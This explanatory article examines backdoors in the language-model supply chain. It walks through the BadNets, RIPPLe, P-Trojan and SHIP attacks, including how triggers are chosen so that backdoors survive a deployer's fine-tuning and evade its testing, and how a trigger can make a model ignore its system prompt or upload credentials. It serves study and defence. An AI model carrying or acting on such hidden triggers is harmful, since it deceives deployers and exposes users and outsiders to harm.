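# Backdoors in the AI supply chain: the model provider, the deployer and the end user

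## The three parties and what each controls

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular kind of input. Someone plants it deliberately, through training or by editing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The model works normally on all other input, so people using it for ordinary purposes have no reason to suspect anything.

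Backdoors spread when one organisation inherits a model from another. Companies that build products on large language models often start from somebody else's model, as the software-security foundation OWASP notes in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*. Problems can also enter the supply chain through data, software, hardware and outside services, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

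The model provider trains or releases the base model and controls its weights until release. The deployer adapts that model and offers it as a service (EU law defines "deployer" differently). The end user sends inputs to the service and sees only its outputs.

### Composer 2 as an example

In March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, launched Composer 2, a model that reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-source model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. No one has alleged a backdoor in either model. The chain is a good example because Cursor described its own part in some detail, and because *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) cites it as a case of a developer starting from another party's weights.

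The provider here is Moonshot, whose model Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters (weights), of which 32 billion are active at a time. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives four reasons for choosing it: how well it predicted the code in Cursor's own codebase, its knowledge of coding, how well it kept track of changing state, and how efficiently it would run. These are sensible criteria for a coding product, but none of them helps determine whether the weights contain a backdoor.

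Cursor, the deployer, then continued the model's pre-training (the broad, early stage in which a model learns to predict text) on a large body of text, mostly code. It next trained the model briefly on example solutions to coding tasks, and finally trained it at large scale by trial and reward in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench, a test set Cursor draws from its engineers' coding sessions, and Composer 2 scored 61.3. A third company, Fireworks AI, ran the copies of the model that produced the attempts during the final training stage, so even this well-documented chain has more than three parties when end users are included.

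The end users are programmers, who at first did not know whose model they were using because Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi. According to VentureBeat, a developer found the name within hours by routing the editor's traffic through a proxy on his own machine and reading the model identifier. Cursor then confirmed it, and its vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, as eWeek reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor puts the share of its own additional training at 85%. Neither percentage shows whether a backdoor in the base would have survived, if there had been one. All the later training started from Moonshot's weights, and its effect on a planted behaviour would have to be tested by experiment.

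### Who can see what

The table assumes that the provider has released the weights and the deployer runs its own copy. If the deployer instead rents the model through the provider's servers, the provider also sees every query and the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's input).

| | Provider | Deployer | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Controls them until release | Receives the finished file, without a view of how it came about | Cannot see them, and may not know which base model it is |
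| Pre-training data | Chooses it, though outsiders may have written parts of it | Usually cannot see it | Cannot see it |
| Fine-tuning data | Cannot see it, but may guess the task | Controls it | Cannot see it |
| System prompt | Cannot see it | Writes it | Normally can neither read nor change it |
| User queries | Cannot see them | Receives them and can keep logs | Writes them, or passes on other people's text |
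| Trigger | Knows it if the provider planted the backdoor | Does not know it | Usually does not know it, but may supply it |

Much of this division follows Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who set out the three roles in *System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains* for an attack in which the user holds the trigger. They assume that the deployer has no access to user queries, and the table differs from their account in that row. Their assumption may hold where a customer runs the model on its own machines, but an online service receives each query on its servers and could search its logs after an incident. So a deployer may well have the trigger among millions of stored messages but no way to recognise it.

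A provider that plants a backdoor also has incomplete information. In Zhan and colleagues' set-up, it knows what sort of work the deployer wants done and what software surrounds the model, but it never sees the deployer's training data. It has to release the weights without knowing whether the backdoor will work.

One organisation can fill several of these roles, as *Lifting the Veil on the Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out. A company that fine-tunes a base model and publishes the result is a deployer to the company that supplied the base model and a provider to whoever downloads its version.

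### Fine-tuning, triggers and the two rates

Fine-tuning is any further training that adapts an existing model by changing its parameters. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term this broadly in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. Two kinds recur in the experiments on backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example outputs, such as a transcript of a programmer fixing a bug. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Benign fine-tuning is either kind done on clean data by a deployer who is unaware of any backdoor.

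Either method can update every weight in the model. Training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged takes less compute. The most common type of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). People share adapters as separate files, so a deployer can start with a sound base model and pick up a backdoor from the adapter.

The input pattern that activates a backdoor is the trigger, and the behaviour that follows is the payload. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write this as a model with two modes. Let *o* be everything the model currently observes and *t* the trigger:

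$$
\pi(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if } t \text{ appears in } o \\ \pi^{*}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here $\pi^{*}$ is the normal behaviour and $\pi^{\dagger}$ the malicious one. The formula describes what the attacker wants, but in real backdoors the payload sometimes fails to appear when the trigger is present and sometimes appears when it is absent. Researchers measure a separate rate for each failure.

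The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the correct trigger on which the payload appears. Zhan and colleagues measured both for a backdoor they planted in a coding model with 7 billion parameters. The trigger was a certain comment in a code file, and the payload was a command that uploads a file of credentials to the attacker. Acting as the deployer, they then trained the model on clean tasks, first with SFT and then with RL. Finally, they tested it on 100 inputs with the comment and on the same 100 without it.

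- With the comment, the model issued the upload command on 20 inputs. The attack success rate is 20/100, or 20%.
- Without it, the model issued the command on none. The false trigger rate is 0/100, or 0%.

The attack success rate was 100% before the clean training. The backdoor's persistence is how much of that rate remains after later training. A fall from 100% to 20% is a large loss, but it still leaves a working attack.

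In a sample of only 100, twenty successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 29% (a 95% interval), and zero false triggers are compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 3%. The uncertainty about false triggers matters because even a rate of 0.1% would produce a thousand unexplained uploads a day on a service that handles a million requests daily, and someone would notice. Zhan and colleagues measure false triggers on clean inputs, whereas Yan and colleagues use inputs that hold only part of the trigger or have its parts in the wrong order. The second test is harsher, so the two papers' false trigger rates are not comparable.

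### Why the deployer's tests find nothing

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early paper on backdoored neural networks, describes how a careful customer checks a delivered model. The customer measures the model's accuracy on a held-back set of examples and accepts the model if the accuracy reaches some threshold. A backdoored model passes this check because it is accurate on ordinary examples, so the attacker does not need to see the held-back set. One of the paper's backdoored models, a street-sign detector, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images and misread a stop sign only when the sign carried a particular sticker.

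The weakness lies in the sampling. Suppose that the trigger turns up in one ordinary input out of a million and the deployer runs 10,000 tests. The chance that even one test contains the trigger is

$$
1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%
$$

With an attack success rate of 20%, the chance of seeing the payload drops to about 0.2%. One in a million is a high estimate for how often the trigger appears, since the attacker picks the trigger and can choose something far rarer.

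Better tests of ordinary behaviour are unlikely to show a deployer that a model has a backdoor. Besides its main benchmark, Cursor evaluates how Composer 2 handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, refrains from editing when it should only answer, writes clean code and copes with interruptions. These evaluations measure how well the model handles realistic requests, which a deployer needs to know, but such requests are unlikely to contain a trigger string that almost nobody writes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists the ability to survive standard functional testing as one way model backdoors differ from traditional software backdoors. OWASP recommends that deployers also attack a third-party model themselves before adopting it, and warns that a supplier can tune a model to pass published benchmarks. Such an attack will reveal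 a backdoor only if the tester happens on the trigger or something close enough to it.

A cryptographic hash or signature can show that the file on the deployer's disk is the one the provider released. If that file already contained a backdoor, the hash will still match. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, makes the general point that such records improve transparency without establishing that a model behaves safely.

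Benign fine-tuning, like the tests, can miss the trigger. If the deployer's training data does not contain it, the model is never trained to respond to it correctly or penalised for producing the payload. Any weakening of the backdoor is then a side effect of training on other inputs.

### Variants of the arrangement

A provider may be malicious, or it may be a victim itself. OWASP describes attackers who take over a supplier's account on a model-sharing site, set up a lookalike account, or get inside a supplier and tamper with an adapter during production. It also describes an attacker who poisons a public dataset and waits for somebody to train on it. A provider deceived in this way releases the backdoor in good faith and does not know the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues cite evidence that a small number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor. In each case the deployer gets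 a bad file from a source it trusted, but whether the provider was malicious or deceived matters when the deployer asks it for help or a court considers who is at fault.

Someone then has to trigger the backdoor. In Yan and colleagues' attack, a user who colludes with the provider types the trigger to escape the deployer's system prompt. A user can also trigger a backdoor unknowingly, because triggers have long included more than odd strings. Li and colleagues list subject matter and cues in another language among the forms in the literature. A backdoor tied to a subject goes off whenever a user brings that subject up.

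The third route is text from outside the company. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) considers a company assistant that processes incoming emails, support tickets and documents. The attacker, who is also the model's provider, sends the company an ordinary-looking email with a few sentences in a biblical or poetic style. That style triggers the backdoor, and the assistant inserts the attacker's link into the summary or draft reply, although no employee has done anything unusual. Similarly, Zhan and colleagues suppose that an attacker might leave the trigger for a coding agent in a repository file.

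Who gets hurt depends largely on who triggers the backdoor. A colluding user mainly harms the deployer, by getting paid features for free or by making the service produce material that embarrasses its owner. If a trigger in a repository file makes the agent upload credentials, the user bears the loss. A backdoor can also harm people who never used the service, such as a customer who clicks a link in the assistant's reply or drivers near a car that misreads a stop sign. The table above omits these outsiders, who have the least chance of protecting themselves.

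### How this differs from poisoning the deployer's data

Much of the work on backdoors concerns two parties, an attacker and a developer whose training data the attacker tampers with. Boisvert and colleagues study this attack alongside the inherited backdoor, for developers who train agents to use websites and tools. In the direct version, the attacker poses as a data supplier and slips in recorded sessions where the trigger precedes a malicious action. In a less direct version, the developer collects its own sessions by having a strong "teacher" model browse the web. Without touching the developer's files, the attacker plants hidden instructions next to the trigger on a page that the teacher visits. The teacher follows the instructions, the recording goes into the training set, and the new agent learns to associate the trigger with the malicious action.

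In both versions, the poisoned examples are in the deployer's own dataset, so the deployer could look for them. Screening that dataset doesn't help find an inherited backdoor, because every example in it may be clean. The evidence is spread through the model's billions of weights, and OWASP says that inspecting a model's file gives little assurance compared with reading open-source code.

A backdoor in the base model is harder for the attacker to preserve, because it has to survive the deployer's later training, which uses data the attacker has not seen and lasts as long as the deployer chooses. Poison in the deployer's own data enters at the last stage, so there may be no further training that could remove the backdoor.

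## Backdoors built to survive retraining: BadNets, RIPPLe and P-Trojan

A backdoor in a base model can survive the deployer's training only if something about the released weights protects it. Research groups in 2017, 2020 and 2026 gave different explanations of what could protect it, and each tested its backdoor against more demanding training than the last.

### A backdoor in layers the deployer leaves alone

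In the simplest case the deployer never changes the part of the model that holds the backdoor. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained a network on American traffic signs in three broad classes (stop, speed limit and warning) and planted a backdoor that made it misread signs that had a small sticker on them. Then, playing the deployer, they retrained it to recognise five classes of Swedish signs, using photographs without stickers.

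The network's convolutional layers turn an image into features, such as edges and shapes, and its fully connected layers use those features to choose a class. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers unchanged and retrained all the fully connected layers from scratch, a common practice in image recognition. For comparison, they did the same with an American network without a backdoor.

| American network that the deployer started from | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy on Swedish signs with the sticker |
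|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored and strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

On signs without the sticker, the backdoored network was slightly more accurate than the clean one, so a deployer would have had no reason to reject it. The sticker lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. It also lowered the clean network's accuracy by 2.5 points, which leaves about 11 points due to the backdoor. The backdoor's share of the loss varied by type of sign. On warning signs, the clean network lost 17 points and the backdoored one 23, so most of that loss was not due to the backdoor. On mandatory signs, the clean network lost 5 points and the backdoored one 22.

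The larger fall of 25% in Gu and colleagues' summary comes from the strengthened version. They found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the sticker was present, and they amplified the signals reaching those neurons before release. Accuracy on stickered Swedish signs then dropped to 45.1%, 25 points below the honest network on the same signs. The strengthening also lowered clean accuracy to about four points below the honest network's, and stronger versions lowered it far more. A deployer with an honest network for comparison might have noticed the difference.

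The same neurons still fired at the sticker after the Swedish retraining because the deployer had not changed their layer. But the retraining images did not activate those neurons, so their connections to the new fully connected layers received no gradient and probably stayed close to their random starting values. If so, the attacker could disrupt the Swedish network but could not choose its answer.

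This protection depends entirely on which weights the deployer retrains, and updating all of them removes the protection. Latent backdoors, an attack from 2019, also rely on the deployer leaving some of the model unchanged.

### What one step of clean training does to a backdoor

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied a deployer who does update every weight. Their main test model was BERT, a language model that developers commonly fine-tuned to classify text. They began by working out what the first step of the deployer's training does to a backdoor.

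Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights. The backdoor loss $L_{bd}(\theta)$ measures how far the model is from producing the payload on triggered inputs, so a low value means a backdoor that works well. The clean loss $L_{cl}(\theta)$ measures the model's errors on the deployer's own task. Each loss has a gradient, a vector pointing in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Call the two gradients $G_{bd}$ and $G_{cl}$. The deployer knows only about the clean loss and moves the weights against its gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$:

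$$
\theta' = \theta - \eta\, G_{cl}
$$

For a small step, the slope of the backdoor loss at the old weights gives a good estimate of its value at the new ones:

$$
L_{bd}(\theta') \approx L_{bd}(\theta) + G_{bd} \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\,(G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl})
$$

The inner product $G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}$ is a single number, positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

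Suppose that the backdoor loss is 0.10 and the learning rate is 0.01.

- If the inner product is −2, the new backdoor loss is 0.10 − 0.01 × (−2) = 0.12. The clean step has weakened the backdoor.
- If the inner product is +2, the new loss is 0.10 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.08. The clean step has strengthened the backdoor, although the deployer's data contained no trigger.

Gradient compatibility is the extent to which a training step on clean data also lowers the backdoor loss. In the example, it is low in the first case, which is bad for the attacker, and high in the second, which is good for the attacker.

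One step makes little practical difference, since raising the loss from 0.10 to 0.12 lowers the payload's probability only from about 90% to about 89%. If the payload is one of two possible labels, the model stops outputting it once its probability falls below half, at a loss of about 0.69. At a constant rise of 0.02 per step, that would take 30 steps.

The loss will not keep rising at a constant rate, though. With an inner product of +2, the same arithmetic would bring the loss to zero after five steps and below zero after six, which is impossible for this kind of loss. The arithmetic fails because the gradients are slopes at one particular setting of the weights. Each step the deployer takes changes the weights slightly, which also changes the gradients, so an inner product that began positive can become negative later in training.

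Even for a single step, the estimate ignores curvature. The next term in the expansion is

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, G_{cl}^{\top} H\, G_{cl}
$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the backdoor loss. If $G_{cl}^{\top} H\, G_{cl}$ is 400, this term adds 0.5 × 0.0001 × 400 = 0.02 to the loss and cancels the whole gain in the second case. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. In their main experiments Kurita and colleagues used Adam, a common training method that scales the update of each weight separately, and this can alter the size or even the sign of the effect.

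### RIPPLe: a penalty on conflicting gradients

What the attacker really wants is a set of weights whose backdoor loss will be low after all the deployer's training. Searching for it directly would mean simulating a complete fine-tuning run for every set of weights the attacker considers. Kurita and colleagues avoid this by using the first-order estimate. Their method, RIPPLe (Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning), trains the backdoor on its usual loss plus a penalty:

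$$
L_{bd}(\theta) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; -\,G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}\right)
$$

The number $\lambda$ scales the penalty. An inner product of −2 adds $2\lambda$ to the loss, while zero and +2 add nothing. RIPPLe therefore pushes the attacker's training away from weights where the two gradients conflict, but doesn't reward weights where they agree. To compute $G_{cl}$, the attacker needs either the deployer's dataset, which may be public, or a similar task's dataset.

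Kurita and colleagues combined the penalty with a second technique, which they call embedding surgery. A language model represents each word by a vector, its embedding, and training hardly changes the embedding of a word that is absent from the training data. The attacker picks rare words as triggers and gives them a starting embedding typical of the class it wants the model to predict, such as the average embedding of words of praise. As with the traffic-sign network, the deployer's training then barely changes some of the weights that hold the backdoor, but here this is because the trigger words do not appear in the deployer's data.

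They tested the attack on three kinds of classifier. The trigger was meant to make a negative film review count as positive, an offensive post as harmless, and a spam email as legitimate. The table gives the attack success rate after the deployer's fine-tuning, measured on inputs that did not belong to the attacker's chosen class. A sentiment model without a backdoor wrongly assigned 4.2% of such inputs to that class. "Plain poisoning" is ordinary training on triggered examples, with neither device.

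| Task | Data the attacker had | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with embedding surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Deployer's dataset | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment | IMDb film reviews | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Sentiment | Yelp reviews | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity | Deployer's dataset | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity | Jigsaw comments | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
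| Toxicity | Twitter posts | 79.5% | 87.1% | 100% |
| Spam | Deployer's dataset | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% |
| Spam | Lingspam emails | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% |

An attacker without the deployer's dataset could thus do nearly as well as one who had it, at least on sentiment and toxicity. The penalty helped most with IMDb reviews. With Yelp and Amazon reviews, plain poisoning already succeeded every time, and the penalty only improved clean accuracy by one or two points.

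Spam filters were much harder to backdoor. Plain poisoning ruined the classifier, despite its apparent success in the table, because the score on clean email was 41.0, compared with 99.0 for an unpoisoned model. With the deployer's dataset, the full attack kept the clean score at 98.8 and got 57.8% of spam containing the trigger through the filter. With the stand-in dataset, the clean score fell to 68.8, so any deployer who tested the filter would have rejected it. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signs of spam, such as repeated offers of drugs and quick riches, are too obvious for a backdoor to override easily.

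The triggers in these tests were meaningless strings of letters. In another test, where the attacker had the deployer's dataset, Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies instead. If a negative review mentioned one of them, the model always classified it as positive. A company could use such a backdoor to improve its own ratings without anyone inserting odd text.

All these results come from fairly gentle fine-tuning. When Kurita and colleagues used a higher learning rate and smaller batches of data, the backdoors fared much worse. On sentiment, the full attack succeeded on 63.1% of triggered inputs with the deployer's dataset and on 50% to 56% with a stand-in. The penalty alone did worse still:

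| Data the attacker had (sentiment, harsher fine-tuning) | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with embedding surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's dataset | 39.5% | 50.5% | 63.1% |
| IMDb film reviews | 10.3% | 29.6% | 52.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 25.5% | 14.3% | 50.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 14.7% | 10.3% | 55.8% |

With Yelp and Amazon reviews, an attacker would have done worse with the penalty alone than without it. This is consistent with the limits of the derivation, since larger steps move the weights further from the point where the attacker compared the gradients, and a stand-in dataset makes that comparison less accurate. Embedding surgery made the bigger difference here, but it was not enough by itself either, reaching only 38.6% with the deployer's dataset.

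Kurita and colleagues suggest that a deployer could counter such backdoors by fine-tuning at close to the highest learning rate the model can tolerate. In their sentiment test, the harsher settings lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor from 92.9% to 90.9%, which many deployers would accept. But the full attack still worked on at least half of triggered reviews, and on 82% to 100% of triggered examples in the toxicity test. The deployer would also lose this accuracy without knowing whether there was a backdoor to remove.

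### P-Trojan: choosing a trigger that suits the clean task

RIPPLe's backdoors had to survive one round of training on the task the attacker had prepared for. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, added a second round on different tasks. They used three small language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model refuse to classify a film review when a trigger followed it. The simulated deployer first trained the model on clean reviews and then on school mathematics problems and programming exercises.

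Kurita and colleagues chose a trigger and adjusted the weights to suit it. P-Trojan, Cui and colleagues' attack, begins with the trigger. Before planting the backdoor, the attacker looks for a trigger whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the clean task. The attacker then plants the backdoor by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The measure of agreement is the cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the lengths of the two gradients:

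$$
\cos(G_{bd}, G_{cl}) = \frac{G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}}{\lVert G_{bd} \rVert \, \lVert G_{cl} \rVert}
$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1, for opposite directions, to 1, for the same direction. A trigger made of rare words had a similarity of 0.20, and its attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% after training on clean reviews. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

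Cui and colleagues attribute the fall to conflicting gradients. But the similarity of 0.20 is positive, so by the first-order formula the clean training should have strengthened that backdoor too, though more slowly. Either the gradients began to conflict later in training, or the similarity Cui and colleagues measured is not quite the relevant one. There is some reason to suspect the second, because they take the gradients at the output of the model's last layer rather than at the weights the deployer updates, and they choose the trigger using the model before the attacker planted the backdoor. With only two triggers to compare, something other than the similarity could also explain the difference.

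Better support comes from a control experiment in which Cui and colleagues optimised a trigger only to make the payload likely, ignoring the clean task. If any well-optimised trigger could survive retraining, this one should have done about as well as P-Trojan's. They also tested BadEdit, an existing method that plants a backdoor by editing weights directly. The figures are attack success rates.

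| Model | Backdoor | At release | After clean reviews | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Rare-word trigger | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| | Trigger optimised for the payload | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| | BadEdit | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Rare-word trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | Trigger optimised for the payload | 100% | 4% | 17% |
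| | BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Rare-word trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| | Trigger optimised for the payload | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| | BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The trigger optimised for the payload began at 100% in every model and ended between 15% and 29%. It therefore matters what the attacker optimises a trigger for, not only whether they optimise it.

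Cui and colleagues report that earlier methods lose 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, but none of the nine earlier backdoors in the table had a loss in that range. Six lost between 71% and 100% of their initial success rate, while BadEdit lost about a quarter in one model and almost nothing in the other two. The 50% to 70% figure may refer to the average loss, which is about 62%.

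BadEdit doesn't try to align gradients, so its stability is some evidence against the view that a backdoor needs aligned gradients to last. But its backdoor was weak from the start, with a success rate near 50% in two of the models. Cui and colleagues specify the refusal as the payload only for the other methods. If BadEdit's payload was one of the two sentiment labels, a rate near 50% might be little better than chance.

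Cui and colleagues claim a persistence of over 99% for P-Trojan, though the lowest figure in the table is exactly 99%. The backdoor also persisted in several variations of the experiment on the larger Qwen model. With the two rounds in reverse order, the success rate was 99% after the first and 98% after the second. It was 100% both when the attacker tied the backdoor to mathematics problems instead of reviews and when the deployer went on to train the model to grade reviews on a five-point scale.

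The backdoor sometimes reduced the model's ordinary performance. After both rounds, the larger Qwen model with P-Trojan solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for the same model without a backdoor. When the rounds were reversed, it solved 58%, and the other two models showed no loss in mathematics. A deployer who trained a model without the backdoor alongside it would have seen the gap, though few would suspect a backdoor.

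### What the theorem behind P-Trojan requires

Cui and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that such backdoors will persist. Its first part limits how far apart the backdoor loss and the clean loss can be:

$$
\lvert L_{bd} - L_{cl} \rvert \le \beta D \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(G_{bd}, G_{cl})}
$$

Here $\beta$ limits how fast either loss can change, and $D$ is the greatest distance between two possible outputs of the model's last layer. If the gradients match perfectly, the right-hand side is zero, and a model that does well on the clean task must do equally well on the backdoor. The similarities in the experiment are far from perfect, and raising the similarity from 0.20 to 0.60 lowers the right-hand side by only 29%.

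The proof in Cui and colleagues' appendix has two gaps. It adds up the difference between the gradients along a path from some reference output, but leaves out any difference between the losses at the start of the path. Two losses with the same gradient everywhere can still differ by a constant, so the result holds only if the losses are equal at the reference output, and nothing in the set-up ensures that they are.

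The proof also treats the gradients as though they had similar lengths. Suppose that the greatest length allowed is 1, and that the two gradients have lengths 1 and 0.1 with a cosine similarity of 0.60. The square of the distance between them is

$$
1^2 + 0.1^2 - 2 \times 1 \times 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.89
$$

while the proof says that it can be at most 2 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.80. Lengths this unequal are quite plausible after the attacker has planted the backdoor. A backdoor that already works every time has little left to learn, so its gradient is short.

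The second part of the argument concerns the deployer's training. If that training moves the weights by a distance of at most $\Delta$, then according to Cui and colleagues

$$
L_{bd}(\theta + \delta\theta) \le L_{bd}(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - v\,\Delta\, G \cos(G_{bd}, G_{cl})
$$

where $G$ is the greatest possible length of a gradient and $v$ is a positive constant. This is the first-order estimate again, with an allowance for curvature. The last term helps the attacker and grows in proportion to $\Delta$, but the curvature term grows with its square. The formula guarantees a lower backdoor loss only while $\Delta$ is less than $2vG\cos(G_{bd}, G_{cl})/\beta$. Cui and colleagues conclude that with perfectly aligned gradients the backdoor cannot get worse, which by their own formula is true only of small changes to the weights.

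The formula's curvature allowance also requires the gradient of the loss to change gradually, but the theorem assumes this only of the loss itself. The proof uses the maximum length $G$ in place of the gradients' actual lengths, which exaggerates the term that helps the attacker. When the backdoor's gradient is close to zero, good alignment barely protects the backdoor, and its survival depends more on how firmly the model first learned it. PersistBD, a later attack on AI agents, therefore measures a backdoor's strength and its gradient compatibility separately.

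The proof's most important assumption is that the deployer's single training step follows the gradient of the clean task the attacker had in mind. The theorem does not cover training on mathematics or programming, which takes many steps along other gradients, so the evidence that P-Trojan survives the second round is experimental.

### Methods against forgetting also preserve the backdoor

A model trained on new tasks tends to lose some of its ability on old ones. One remedy is replay, in which the deployer mixes clean examples of the old task into the new training data. Another is to freeze part of the model so training cannot change it. Cui and colleagues tried both during the second round on the larger Qwen model.

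| Second round of training | Attack success rate | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Part of the model frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

Replay and freezing both preserved the model's ability to classify reviews, but they also preserved the backdoor. Replay brings back the gradient that the attacker chose the trigger to match. Freezing is more like retraining the traffic-sign network on Swedish signs, because it prevents some of the weights from changing, but in this test it also left the model almost unable to program.

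The paper's appendix shows that the main results for the two larger models include replay. Without replay, P-Trojan's persistence in the larger Qwen model was 67%, which is still a working attack. The smallest model kept 99% without replay, so replay isn't always necessary, but 67% is the more relevant figure for a deployer who moves on to new tasks without trying to preserve the old one.

Cui and colleagues regard the first round of training as the worst case for the attacker, because the deployer trains on clean examples of the same task that carries the backdoor. That is true of an ordinary backdoor, but the attacker chose P-Trojan's trigger to agree with exactly this training, so surviving it is less impressive than surviving training on unrelated tasks. The experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, whereas Composer 2's base model has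 about a trillion parameters and Cursor trained it largely by reinforcement learning.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, also designed an attack that gets help from the deployer's clean data, in this case for image models. They choose a trigger that a clean model already represents much like the attacker's target class, for example dogs. Planting the backdoor makes the two representations even more similar. If the deployer's task includes dogs, its clean dog photographs train the model to keep recognising those features, which helps preserve its response to the trigger. The attacker doesn't need to see the deployer's data but must guess one of the deployer's classes, because a trigger that imitates a dog can't produce the label "dog" in a classifier that lacks it. Wang and colleagues report success rates of nearly 100% on most of the six tasks they tested.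 They class both BadNets and RIPPLe as attacks that fine-tuning can erase.

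## A user who holds the trigger: the SHIP attack

A backdoor that outlasts the deployer's training does nothing until somebody supplies the trigger. In SHIP (System prompt HIjacking via Permutation triggers), which Yan and colleagues published in 2025, one of the deployer's own customers supplies it on purpose. The attack has three stages:

1. The provider trains a base model to disregard its system prompt whenever a secret trigger appears in the user's message.
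2. The deployer, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tunes the model to follow system prompts and puts it into service.
3. A user who has obtained the trigger adds it to a request, and the model answers as if the deployer had given it no instructions.

Suppose the service is a mathematics tutor whose system prompt confines it to mathematics. The tutor declines when a user asks how to start a vegetable garden, but it gives gardening advice if the user scatters the trigger through the same question.

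Many backdoors produce an output the attacker fixed in advance, such as a wrong label or a refusal. SHIP's payload depends on the user's request, so the user can decide how to use the backdoor long after the provider has released the model. The provider and the user only have to share the trigger. The provider doesn't need to know which services will use the model, and the user doesn't need to have the weights or see the system prompt.

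In *ASPIRER*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same work, the user buys the trigger from the provider, perhaps on an underground marketplace. Yan and colleagues compare the attack to the SolarWinds and CCleaner breaches, in which malicious code reached customers through trusted software vendors. The customers in those breaches were victims, whereas the user here takes part in the attack by buying the trigger. The preprint cites no case of anyone selling a trigger for a language model.

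### A trigger that depends on order

SHIP's trigger consists of several components, which can be common words. The backdoor activates only if all of them appear in a set order, though other words may come between them. A single common word wouldn't stand out as a trigger, but ordinary text would often activate the backdoor. A rare string of letters is more reliable, but it looks odd and a filter can catch it.

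Let the components be $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_n$ and the words of the message $t_1, \ldots, t_m$. The trigger is present if there are positions

$$
1 \le i_1 < i_2 < \cdots < i_n \le m \quad \text{with} \quad t_{i_k} = \sigma_k \text{ for every } k
$$

With three components A, B and C, a message containing A, then B, then C activates the backdoor. A message with only A and C, or with B, then A, then C, should not. If each component appears once and all orders are equally likely, the chance of the correct order is one in six for three components and one in 24 for four.

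SHIP builds on the unordered trigger in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023). Huang, Zhao and colleagues put one key word in the instruction part of the prompt and another in the input part, and trained the model to produce the payload only when both were present. A customer of a deployed service can't write in the system prompt, so SHIP puts the whole trigger in the user's message.

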